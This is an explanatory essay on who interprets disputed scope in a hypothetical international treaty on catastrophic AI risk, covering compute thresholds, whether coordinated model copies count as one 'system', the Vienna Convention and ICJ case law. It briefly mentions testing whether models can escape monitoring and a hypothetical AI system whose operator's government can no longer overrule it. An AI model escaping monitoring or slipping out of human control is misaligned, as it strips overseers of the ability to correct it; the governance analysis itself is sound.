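# Who decides what an international AI agreement covers: interpretive authority over disputed scope

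## The question and the law behind it

An international agreement on catastrophic AI risk would be a treaty in which states promise to prevent AI from causing harm on the largest scale, and otherwise leave the technology unrestricted. Any such treaty has to define what it covers, and developers will keep building systems that its drafters did not foresee. A disagreement over whether a system or activity falls under the treaty's definitions is a scope dispute. International law has no general legislature to settle such disputes, and no court whose jurisdiction every state must accept. Who decides therefore depends on the treaty's terms and, where it has no relevant terms, on default rules, most of which are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

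### An invented case

Suppose a treaty bars deploying "an AI system capable of causing catastrophic harm". An annex presumes this capability in any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. (An operation is one arithmetical step, and the total roughly measures the computing used to train the model.) A company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, 60% of the annex figure, and runs ten thousand copies of it. The copies divide up the work, pass results to one another and pursue a common goal. They add nothing to the training total, because the company trained the model only once. The company's home state considers the deployment lawful, but another party says the treaty forbids it.

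Part of this dispute is over whether "system" means a single model or the whole group of copies working together. This is a question of treaty interpretation, and the answer would apply to every party and every company. The annex raises a smaller interpretive question, because it presumes capability above 10^26 but has no rule for models below that threshold. The home state may read this as a safe harbour for those models. The other state can reply that a presumption only settles who has to prove what, so below the threshold someone must demonstrate the capability instead of assuming it.

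Even if everyone accepts that the group is one system, somebody still has to find out whether it could cause catastrophic harm. That takes tests, access to the model and a judgement about what the test results mean, because the text of the agreement can't show what the system is able to do. A classification decision is a ruling on whether a particular system meets a definition whose meaning is settled.

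The other state may also complain that the 10^26 threshold is now too high. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations may be able to do what the drafters expected only from models above the threshold. If so, the remedy is to amend the treaty's text or annexes by the procedure the treaty lays down. Lowering the figure to 5 × 10^25 would bring the company's model under the presumption. But it would not settle the meaning of "system", and the company could switch to a hundred thousand copies of a smaller model.

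Whether a decision counts as an interpretation, an amendment or a classification affects when and how widely it applies. An interpretation states what the words meant all along. If "system" always included coordinated groups, the home state has been in breach since the day the company switched the copies on. An amendment applies only from the date it takes effect and, under the Vienna Convention's default rule, binds only the states that accept it. A classification decision applies to one system, though other companies will certainly look to it as a guide.

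Amendment is usually slower and harder than interpretation or classification, because many states have to agree and some must go back to their parliaments. This creates a temptation to change the rules under another label. If an expert board with power only to classify finds that model after model trained with around 6 × 10^25 operations is capable of catastrophe, developers will soon treat that figure as the real threshold, and the board will in effect have amended the annex without any state's agreement. If the board rules that the ten thousand copies are dangerous together, it has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that a group counts as a system. A body with power only to interpret can in effect classify, by defining a term so narrowly that it fits exactly one company's deployment. States can misuse their powers too. A home state that classifies its own companies' systems can find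 each of them harmless until the definition covers nothing, and a majority that controls the annex can raise the threshold to exempt one favoured developer.

The line between interpretation and classification is not always sharp either. Suppose the parties agree that copies form one system when they "share a task". Deciding whether the copies in a particular deployment meet that test can still require interpretation. If half of them serve separate customers but report to the same controlling program, the answer depends on what "share" means as well as on the facts.

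### Models below the threshold

The technical half of the case is close to fact. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the company had until then kept such figures private, as its competitors generally do. The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones could still exceed 10^26. An annex like the invented one would probably still cover some models, but it would miss much of what a leading developer sells.

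凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can let capable models through. He said reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. The model in the invented case would exceed that figure six times over. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. He is discussing domestic rules, but he openly argues for amending the threshold because it is too high.

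A fixed compute threshold can become outdated as training methods improve. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, was less sure. If a developer finds methods that are k times as efficient, a model that once needed C operations needs only C/k. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods available since then are about three times as efficient. A developer could then match it with 10^26. Both inputs are an outsider's guesses. If they are right, the invented annex would plainly cover the original model, but a presumption for "more than" 10^26 operations would miss an equally capable model trained with exactly that many.

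Even counting operations takes some interpretation. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then refine it, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. "Trained with" could refer to the first stage alone or to both. backslashN reports that Anthropic had to clarify that its own figure includes the second stage. Nesov's estimates also distinguish operations on 8-bit numbers from those on 16-bit numbers, which chips perform at different speeds. If an annex refers only to "operations", it is unclear whether the two kinds count equally.

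Classification would be harder still, because capability does not follow any single training measure closely. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before refinement, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 on pretraining loss but worse on the index, 137 against 149. The comparison between companies is rough, since they measure loss on different data and the index results come from different test configurations. Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators inside the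 laboratories. A treaty that adopted this approach would avoid relying on an outdated number, but it would give far more discretion to whoever classifies, because they would have to weigh those results against each other.

### Where AI diplomacy stands

The treaty is the part of the case that has no real-world counterpart. As of early December 2026, no treaty limited to catastrophic AI risk is in force. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that governments and companies have reached no consensus on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them.

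Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Their governments did announce a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The first incident could therefore lead to a dispute over the channel's scope.

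The two governments describe the channel in different words. The White House text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the Chinese one, refers to "SI incidents". SI is short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI incidents". Today everyone knows that the two terms are meant to match. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and a government that wanted to keep an embarrassing accident off the channel could one day argue that the American wording covers only incidents involving such systems.

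A second meeting followed in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The news reports cited here rest on Bessent's account, which leaves the agreement's scope unclear. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as referring to "any" military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes an understanding about major military decisions and adds that neither side has explained how it will work. Unless the two governments publish an agreed text, outsiders cannot tell which version is right.

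Negotiations among larger groups of states have produced more documents. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to establish the organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Founding an organisation is different from limiting what states may let companies deploy. On autonomous weapons, a review conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva in November without a commitment to binding rules. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed to work towards a possible accord by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) recounts that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the states undertook to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument",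 whose legal status is unsettled. Delegations that dispute a single verb before any treaty exists will probably also dispute the meaning of "system" once one does.

### How a treaty binds a state, and how to read one

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. States can also bind themselves orally, but the Convention's rules are for written agreements. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Negotiators settle a text and governments sign it. For most important treaties, each state must then ratify, or formally confirm its consent, usually after its parliament has approved. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

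The company in the invented case is not a party to the treaty. The treaty obliges the company's home state to prevent the deployment, which the state does through its own laws and regulators. The dispute is therefore between two governments, and the home state has a reason to prefer the narrow reading, because it would otherwise have to shut down one of its own companies.

Under the general rule in Article 31(1) of the Convention, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their "ordinary meaning", taking them "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". Context includes the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes. Object and purpose are what the treaty as a whole is for. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, intended interpreters to consider these elements together, so they may not rely on dictionary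 definitions alone or go straight to the purpose. The International Court of Justice treats the rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. This matters for AI because China is a party to the Convention, while the United States has signed but never ratified it.

Applied to the ten thousand copies, the rule gives each side something.

- Ordinary meaning: a system is commonly a set of parts working together, which suits the group. But ten thousand laptops running the same program are still ten thousand computers, and the home state will say the same of the copies.
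- Context: the main text says "system" and the annex says "model". Drafters who use two words usually mean two things, so a system may be larger than a model. The home state can answer that the annex shows what the drafters had in mind, namely single models.
- Object and purpose: a treaty against catastrophe would be odd if a company could avoid it by running many smaller models in place of one large one. On the other hand, the parties agreed to restrict only catastrophic risks, and that limit was part of the bargain. An interpreter who asks only what would make the world safer will end up covering everything.

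If those points leave the meaning ambiguous, the Convention allows an interpreter to consult the drafting records. If the records showed that the delegates had discussed groups of agents and deliberately left them out, that would help the home state considerably.

The reading that includes the group looks somewhat stronger here, mainly because of the two different words, but a competent lawyer could defend the other reading in good faith. Article 31(1) sets out how to interpret a treaty, but not who has the authority to interpret it.

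### Who could decide

If the treaty doesn't say who interprets it, each state interprets it for itself. The home state and the other party may read "system" differently, and neither state's reading binds the other. The parties have much more power when they act together, because under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take account of their later agreement on what the treaty means.

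Many treaties give the parties a regular place to reach such agreements, called a conference of the parties. All states bound by the treaty meet there, often every year or two, to take decisions under it, and their delegates vote on behalf of their governments. The conference can discuss what "system" means and, if the treaty gives it the power, change the annex.

A scientific advisory board is a group of experts who advise the parties. They usually serve in a personal capacity, so they do not take instructions from the states that nominated them. They could test the copies or recommend tests, though the parties may remain free to ignore their advice.

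Both of these meet only occasionally, while a company can deploy a system overnight. The complaint would probably go first to the secretariat, the permanent staff that runs a treaty's daily business, usually under a director-general. Some treaties also have an executive council, a small group of selected member states that acts between conferences, and some draft AI treaties would create one. Such a council can move quickly, but the home state may have a seat on it, or may resent being left out.

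The last candidate is a court, such as the International Court of Justice, or a panel of arbitrators whom the two sides choose for the case. Neither can act without the consent of the states in dispute. States can give that consent in advance through a compromissory clause, which lets a party take a dispute to judges or arbitrators without getting the other side's consent again. Judges are well equipped to decide whether "system" includes a group. They would need experts to explain what ten thousand coordinated copies can do, and they have no authority to lower the figure of 10^26.

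## Later agreements and practice among the parties

Under Article 31(3), an interpreter must consider what the parties later agreed about the treaty's meaning or application. They can agree explicitly, through a subsequent agreement (Article 31(3)(a)), or through subsequent practice, which is later conduct in applying the treaty that shows they agree on its meaning (Article 31(3)(b)). If their conduct does not show agreement, an interpreter may still use it under Article 32 as a supplementary aid, along with the drafting records, but does not have to.

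Most of the detail comes from the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018). The thirteen conclusions, which have a long commentary, are non-binding guidance. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2018 and encouraged their circulation, according to the Commission's online guide, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to interpretation of treaties*.

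### Who has to agree

All parties to a treaty must join a subsequent agreement. It can take any form, such as a protocol, an exchange of letters or an oral agreement, as long as the parties act together and deliberately. Its purpose must also be to interpret or apply the treaty. In 1999 Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal considered whether an immigration booklet showed that Britain and China had agreed on the meaning of their 1984 declaration on the territory. The booklet's compilers said they had drawn on the "common view" of the two sides, but the court was not persuaded, because the booklet's purpose was not to interpret or apply the declaration.

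A joint statement on AI could fail for the same reason. A declaration by all the parties to the invented treaty that coordinated agents are dangerous would not settle whether ten thousand copies make one "system". A sentence recording that the parties understand the word to include coordinated copies would settle it. Ratification can take years, but the parties would not have to wait for the treaty to enter into force, because the International Law Commission counts as "subsequent" anything that happens after negotiators have fixed the text.

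Practice under Article 31(3)(b) must also establish the agreement of all the parties, but an interpreter can infer that agreement from separate acts. These include implementing laws, official statements at conferences or in litigation, and the judgments of national courts. In 2008 the United States argued before a tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) that separate acts by the three member governments amounted to a subsequent agreement. The tribunal found too little evidence of a subsequent agreement, but held that the same evidence established the governments' agreement through practice. According to the Commission, an agreement that states reach through separate acts has the same authority as one they reach at a single meeting, but is harder to prove.

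Practice under Article 32 can come from a single party. The International Law Commission (2018) recounts that, in a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over a river island, the International Court of Justice drew support from an expert report that one side had commissioned and kept internal. Under either article, the practice must be in good faith. A government that plainly misapplies the treaty to protect one of its companies is not applying it, so its conduct is not evidence of what the treaty means.

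An interpretation that all the parties share is called "authentic" because it comes from the states that made the treaty. An interpreter must take it into account together with the text, context and purpose, but could in principle still conclude that the words mean something else. Parties that want more certainty can make their shared interpretations binding in the treaty itself. NAFTA, for example, made interpretations by a commission of its member governments binding on the tribunals that heard investors' claims.

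### Silence, weight and modification

In a treaty with many parties, most governments never act on most provisions, so practice could rarely establish agreement if every party had to act. The Commission's tenth conclusion therefore sets no minimum number of states that must act. The others can accept a practice by staying silent, but only when the circumstances call for some reaction. The parties must also be aware of the shared understanding and accept it, so similar conduct by several governments does not by itself establish agreement.

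The classic case is *Temple of Preah Vihear*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1962. A 1904 treaty between France and Siam, now Thailand, set the border with what is now Cambodia along a watershed. French officers then made a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side. Siam received the map and did not protest for decades. The Court held that a map of Siam's own border called for a reaction within a reasonable time, and that Siam had accepted it by not reacting. Few situations call for a reply so clearly. The Commission's thirteenth conclusion is that when a treaty's expert body announces its reading of the treaty, a government's silence should not be presumed to mean acceptance. Otherwise, states would have to respond to every committee report.

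Even where practice exists, its weight under the ninth conclusion depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it. A law that requires a licence for "coordinated groups of model copies" is good evidence of how a state interprets "system". A general AI safety law that also covers such groups is weaker evidence, because the legislature may have chosen to go beyond its treaty duties.

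Under the seventh conclusion, practice can widen or narrow the range of possible interpretations, but parties are presumed to intend to interpret a treaty, not to amend or modify it. The Commission adds that states have not generally recognised a power to modify a treaty through practice alone. In 1966 it proposed an article allowing this, but governments removed it at the Vienna conference in 1968.

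In real cases, interpreting a treaty is hard to distinguish from modifying it. Thailand argued that the true watershed ran elsewhere and left the temple on its side. The Court did not determine where the watershed ran, reasoning that both countries had, by their conduct, adopted an interpretation under which the map prevailed over the treaty's description of the border. Similarly, the UN Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for the Security Council's substantive decisions, but the Council has long adopted such decisions even when a permanent member abstains. The Court accepted this practice in 1971 because the UN's members had generally accepted it. In a 2009 judgment it went further, remarking that practice can depart from the parties' original intent if it reflects their tacit agreement.

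The presumption therefore makes it difficult to claim that the parties have informally amended their treaty. But it also gives a court that wants to respect a practice all the parties share a reason to call that practice interpretation, even when it fits the treaty's wording poorly. States that dislike the result then cannot object that they never ratified an amendment.

### The right to strike

The fullest recent application of these rules concerns a labour treaty. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency with 187 member states, and representatives of employers and workers sit alongside governments in its decision-making bodies. In 1948 it adopted Convention No. 87, on freedom of association. Article 3 gives workers' and employers' organisations the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes". The convention does not contain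 the word "strike".

The resulting scope dispute resembles the one over the ten thousand copies, since both depend on whether a general word includes something the text does not name. But the drafters in 1948 knew what a strike was and may have left it out deliberately, whereas nobody could infer that about a kind of AI deployment that did not exist when an agreement's drafters met.

The reading that the convention covers strikes developed in the ILO's supervisory bodies, mainly its Committee of Experts. The committee's twenty specialists serve as individuals and review governments' reports. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) traces how the committee's view changed. In 1959 the committee saw only "a possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1973 it considered a general ban a considerable restriction on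 unions' right to organise their activities. In 1992 it concluded that Article 3 "includes recourse to strikes", and in 1996 it called the right to strike an intrinsic corollary of the right to organise. Another ILO body, the Committee on Freedom of Association, at first thought that the convention did not address strikes but changed its view in 1977. Five commissions of inquiry between 1971 and 2023 also read the convention as covering strikes. During this period the parties neither amended the convention nor formally agreed on what it meant.

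Employers' representatives began to contest the reading in 1989. They also argued that the Committee of Experts had no authority to interpret conventions, because the ILO's constitution refers disputes over interpretation to the International Court of Justice. At the ILO's annual conference, a committee of governments, employers and workers normally picks cases of non-compliance from the experts' report and discusses them. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases that involved the right to strike. They and the workers could not agree on a list, so the committee examined no cases that year. It has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions on individual countries.

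In July 2023 the workers' vice-chairperson of the ILO's Governing Body, its executive organ, asked it to send the dispute to the Court urgently, according to a chronology by the ILO (2023). The two proposed questions were whether the convention protects the right to strike, and whether the Committee of Experts was competent to decide that it does and to specify the right's limits and conditions. The Governing Body dropped the question about competence before it voted on 10 November 2023. Some participants later urged the Court to address who may define the right. The Court declined because doing so would have restored a question that the Governing Body had deliberately removed.

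#### What the Court decided

On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The Court began with the ordinary meaning of "activities", which generally covers any action in pursuit of an objective. A strike is a temporary stoppage or slowdown by which workers press or resist demands. Article 10 defines an organisation by its purpose of "furthering and defending" its members' interests, which strikes serve. Under the convention, national law determines how far the guarantees apply to the police and the armed forces, but no provision excludes strikes. The Court concluded that the convention's terms, read in context and in light of its purpose, include strikes.

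Four participating states, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland, had argued the opposite. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted that the absence of any explicit reference to strikes was by itself a sign that the convention does not cover them. The Court answered that silence excludes a subject only if the text as a whole, its context and its purpose support that reading.

The Court then considered what the parties had done since 1948 and found no subsequent agreement. It said a supervisory committee's view is not itself the parties' practice, though it can prompt them to react in ways that count as practice. A "significant majority" of the parties had accepted the committees' reading, but a number of others had challenged it over the years, and some objected or expressed reservations during the case itself. This opposition was enough to rule out agreement under Article 31(3)(b).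 The law firm Fietta's *ICJ renders its Advisory Opinion on the Right to Strike* (2026) describes the challenges as consistent, but the Court's word was "occasionally". A state can apparently prevent agreement from forming without protesting continuously.

Only states' objections could have prevented agreement, because only states are parties. The employers had opposed the reading for more than thirty years and halted the supervisory system, but they could not have stopped the governments from agreeing. An AI company that dislikes how governments are starting to read "system" would likewise have to persuade one of them to object.

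That reasoning alone would have given objectors a good deal of protection, but Article 31(3)(c) also requires an interpreter to consider other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. The Court looked at the two main UN human rights covenants of 1966. One expressly protects the right to strike, the other protects freedom of association, and both refer to Convention No. 87. Only eight parties to the convention had not joined the first covenant, and only seven had not joined the second. The Court inferred from this overlap a "common understanding" among the parties that freedom of association under the convention includes the right to strike.

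This is hard to reconcile with the finding on practice. The Court had just held that the parties' conflicting positions ruled out an agreement, yet it then found that the same states shared an understanding on the same point. It noted that Costa Rica and Switzerland had joined the first covenant without a reservation on strikes, and that neither Japan's reservation nor Bangladesh's declaration excluded the right to strike itself. But Japan could consistently accept a duty under one treaty and deny that another treaty contains it. The covenants' references to Convention No. 87 help the Court somewhat, but they are there to stop states from using the covenants to weaken the convention, and they do not define what it covers.

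The Court also gave some weight to silence. Of the four parties that belonged to neither covenant, Comoros, Cuba and Kiribati had each told ILO bodies something that suggested they accepted the reading. For the fourth, Saint Lucia, the Court had found only that there was no sign it had objected. The Court treated Kuwait, which had made a reservation to the covenant's clause on strikes, in the same way. But a small government may leave a committee's report unanswered for many reasons other than agreement. That is the reason for the Commission's warning about silence, and it applies here too, although the warning itself strictly concerns Article 31(3)(b) and bodies that are not organs of an international organisation.

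Finally, the Court used Article 32 to check its result. The drafting records were inconclusive, because most of the discussion in 1947 and 1948 concerned strikes by public officials. The Court found confirmation in the majority's practice, though that practice had failed to show agreement under Article 31(3)(b), and in a 2015 statement by the government members of the Governing Body that freedom of association cannot be fully realised without a right to strike. It also gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, while repeating that it had no obligation to follow them, and found further support in regional human rights treaties. It did not determine the content of the right or the conditions for exercising it.

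#### The dissents and the dropped question

Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud voted against. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) sets out the main objections. Peter Tomka thought the drafting records left little doubt that the negotiators never meant to include a right to strike. He also argued that a reading states had "repeatedly and persistently contested" could not become authoritative guidance. In his view, the Court had in effect answered the question the Governing Body withdrew by giving the committees great weight. Xue Hanqin called the opinion an exercise in human rights advocacy. Two judges in the majority also had doubts about the committees. Dalveer Bhandari would have given their views "due weight", case by case. Dire Tladi thought it premature to assign such views to Article 32.

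Tomka's point about the dropped question is partly fair. The Court never held that the Committee of Experts may issue rulings that bind states. It reached its result from the text first and cited the committee afterwards. In practice, though, a government that defies the committee now knows that the Court is likely to take the committee's view seriously. Vogt, in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87*, goes too far in concluding that the Court comprehensively rejected the employers' claim that the supervisory bodies had exceeded their mandate. The Court deliberately did not address that claim. Völkerrechtsblog more plausibly expects the employers to keep contesting who may define the right. The labour lawyer Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, also reads the opinion as leaving states wide discretion over the right's content and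 conditions.

Palle (2026), in *International Labor Organization (ILO)*, calls the Court's use of state practice innovative and expects it to be influential. The Commission drew the basic distinction as early as 1964, but the Court got a notable amount of support from evidence that had failed the stricter test. It is hard to know how much that evidence mattered, because the Court was already satisfied with its reading of the text. If "activities" had been a narrower word, the majority's practice might not have been enough.

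### Whaling in the Antarctic

An objection had much the same effect in a 2014 judgment. The 1946 whaling convention lets a state permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this provision for a programme in the Southern Ocean that had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand intervened. Both argued that resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, where the convention's parties meet, showed that the parties now allowed researchers to kill whales only if no other method would do.

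The Court replied that Australia and New Zealand had overstated the resolutions' legal significance. Many of them had passed without the support of all the parties and, in particular, without Japan's. They were therefore neither a subsequent agreement nor practice that established one. Other resolutions did have consensus behind them, but these only asked states to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible. They did not prohibit killing when such methods existed. (Votes at a conference of the parties raise further issues, which depend on the powers that a treaty gives the conference.)

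Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four. The Court found that the programme's design and implementation were not reasonable in relation to its stated research aims, partly because Japan had given little attention to non-lethal methods, and it ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan's refusal to support the resolutions had kept them from becoming an authentic interpretation of the convention, but it did not let Japan decide what "for purposes of" means or whether its own programme met that description.

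The judgment and the 2026 opinion treat a dissenting minority the same way under Article 31(3), but they differ on what a majority can still achieve. In 2014 the Court did not weigh the contested resolutions under Article 32, whereas in 2026 it used contested practice to confirm its reading. This may be because the later case involved a "significant majority" of the parties over several decades and a text that already supported the same reading.

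### Ten thousand copies, five years on

Suppose the invented AI treaty has sixty parties. For five years, nine of them have treated coordinated groups of copies as one "system" and have required developers to get a licence before running them. Two other parties object, including the home state of the company with the ten thousand copies. The other forty-nine say nothing.

The sixty states have made no subsequent agreement, because they have never acted together. Their practice does not establish an authentic interpretation either, because two states object, and this would be true even if the other fifty-eight had all passed the same licensing law. Some courts have been more relaxed about exceptions. According to the International Law Commission, the European Court of Human Rights once described a practice as "uniform and consistent" although two states had possibly departed from it. But the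 International Court of Justice has been strict twice, and a government's lawyers would have to expect it to be strict again.

If the two states had also kept quiet, the silence of the forty-nine would matter, but it would count as acceptance only if the situation called for a reply. It might have if the nine had formally notified every party that they understood "system" to include coordinated groups and asked for objections by a certain date. It probably would not have if the nine had only enforced their own laws at home, because a country with no AI developers has little reason to study another country's licensing rules, let alone protest against them.

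Despite the objections, the nine states' practice is admissible under Article 32, though alone it would be weak support. Nine of sixty states is far short of the majority in the strike case, and five years is brief compared with six decades of committee reports. But the practice is specific and repeated, and it would support a reading that the text already slightly favours, since the treaty uses "system" in one place and "model" in another. A court could well conclude that "system" includes the group and cite the nine states' laws as confirmation.

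If the other parties' reading prevailed, the objectors would have no exemption, and the home state would have been in breach all along. A state that objects persistently while a new rule of customary law is forming can generally escape that rule, but a treaty term has one meaning for all its parties. The home state's objection does stop the other parties from treating their own reading as settled, so they have to show that the text supports it. An objection helps a state most when the words are ambiguous and very little when they are clear. The home state also has to consider what else it signs. If nearly all the parties later joined another treaty that defined an AI system to include coordinated groups, the reasoning about the two covenants could be used to apply that definition despite the objection.

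States do best to object early and in writing, before others mistake their silence for consent. They can still object during the proceedings, as some did in the strike case, but disagreement in that case had already been on record for years. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a late objection can undo an agreement that earlier practice has established.

Practice can therefore widen a treaty's scope as far as its wording allows, and the word "system" is quite broad. Practice can do much less to change the annex, because "more than 10^26 operations" cannot mean "more than 5 × 10^25", however many governments use the lower figure in their own laws. If all sixty did so for years without complaint, a lawyer might argue that they had tacitly amended the annex, and the 2009 remark about tacit agreement would support that argument. The presumption against modification would weigh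 heavily against it, especially if the treaty has its own procedure for changing the figure. The parties can still act below the threshold, because the annex creates only a presumption. They could regularly test models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or more and prohibit any that prove capable of catastrophe.

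## Terms whose meaning changes with technology

A treaty can also come to cover new things without any further agreement between its parties. Suppose the invented AI treaty has been in force for fifteen years and two new systems appear. One can design a virus that would kill a million people. The other has killed nobody, but it handles so much of one country's administration that the elected government can no longer overrule the company that runs the system. The first can cause "catastrophic harm" in any sense the drafters could have meant. The treaty may cover the second only if people now use "catastrophic harm" more broadly than the drafters did, and if the newer usage determines what the treaty means.

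Evolutionary interpretation gives a treaty term the meaning it has when an interpreter applies it, rather than the meaning it had when states concluded the treaty. Only the second system needs it, because the first is a new fact that fits the term's original meaning. Courts often rely on both new meanings and new facts in the same passage, so a case that needed only new facts is a clearer place to start.

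### Greenhouse gases as marine pollution

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to prevent, reduce and control "pollution of the marine environment". The terms "climate change" and "greenhouse gas emissions" do not appear in it. When a commission of small island states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what this duty requires on climate change, the tribunal first had to decide whether such emissions are marine pollution at all. ITLOS (2024) found three elements in the convention's definition, all of which must be present:

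- There must be a substance or energy. Greenhouse gases are substances, and heat is a form of energy.
- Humans must introduce it into the marine environment, "directly or indirectly". Carbon dioxide from human activities dissolves in seawater, which the tribunal treated as direct introduction. Greenhouse gases also trap heat in the atmosphere, and the ocean stores it, so humans introduce energy indirectly.
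- The introduction must result, or be likely to result, in "deleterious effects" such as harm to marine life or hazards to human health. Here the tribunal relied on scientific findings about ocean warming, sea level rise and acidification.

The tribunal concluded that the emissions are marine pollution. The ruling was unanimous, according to *Reflections on the ITLOS Advisory Opinion*, published by the British legal research institute BIICL. Some participants had objected that this reading would turn the tribunal into a legislature. But the drafters had set criteria instead of listing pollutants, and the tribunal said the definition covers whatever meets them. It also called the convention a "living instrument" and cited guidelines from 2021 to confirm that "energy" includes heat. But heat was already a form of energy in 1982, and the result doesn't depend on any word having changed its meaning.

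The opinion is close to a classification decision, except that it covers a whole class of activity. Even so, the headline of the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* describes the opinion as "effectively" creating new obligations. It probably felt that way to governments that had never thought of their power stations as polluting the sea. The opinion isn't binding, but a state that disagrees with it has to dispute either the science or the reading of the three elements, because it accepted the definition when it joined.

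### "Commerce" on the San Juan River

The leading case on changed meaning concerns an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. It gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this covered only boats carrying goods. Boats also carried passengers for profit in 1858, but according to Nicaragua, nobody called that commerce at the time, and there were no tourists. Costa Rica argued that "comercio" covered almost any dealings between people, including trips by officials who brought health care and schooling to villages on the Costa Rican bank.

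The judges rejected both readings in the International Court of Justice's *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the judgment that also contains the remark about tacit agreement. They accepted that an interpreter looks for what the parties intended when they made the treaty. The Court had sometimes kept to a term's original meaning for that reason. In 1999, for example, it gave "centre of the main channel" the meaning the phrase had in an 1890 agreement. But parties can also intend a term to have a meaning that changes. The Court held that, as a general rule, an interpreter must presume this intention when two conditions are met:

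1. The parties used a generic term, and must have been aware that its meaning was likely to evolve.
2. They made the treaty for a very long period, or it is "of continuing duration".

"Comercio" met the first condition because it refers to a class of activity. The treaty met the second because it had no end date and settled a border for good. The present meaning of the word therefore applied, and Costa Rican boats could carry anyone who paid a real fare, tourists included. Police boats and free trips remained outside the word "commerce". (The Court found a limited right for villagers to use the river for daily needs, but derived it from the treaty as a whole.)

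Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) says that the 2009 meaning of "commerce" governs, not the 1858 meaning. That is a fair statement of the rule, but the Court never found that the two meanings differed. It said only that the present meaning would prevail "even assuming" that they did. Part of the result also didn't depend on the rule, because tourists are simply new passengers once "commerce" includes carrying passengers for money.

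### Where the test came from

The Court had used the idea before, in an opinion on the territory that is now Namibia. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations placed certain former colonies under the administration of other states as a "sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa, which administered the territory, argued that its type of mandate was in practice not far from annexation. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) rejected this. The Court said that concepts such as the "well-being and development" of peoples were "by definition evolutionary", and that the parties "must consequently be deemed to have accepted them as such". It attributed this acceptance to the parties even though several of the governments that wrote the Covenant ran empires and had no plans to give them up. In light of fifty years of legal change, the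 Court had little doubt that the trust's ultimate objective was self-determination and independence.

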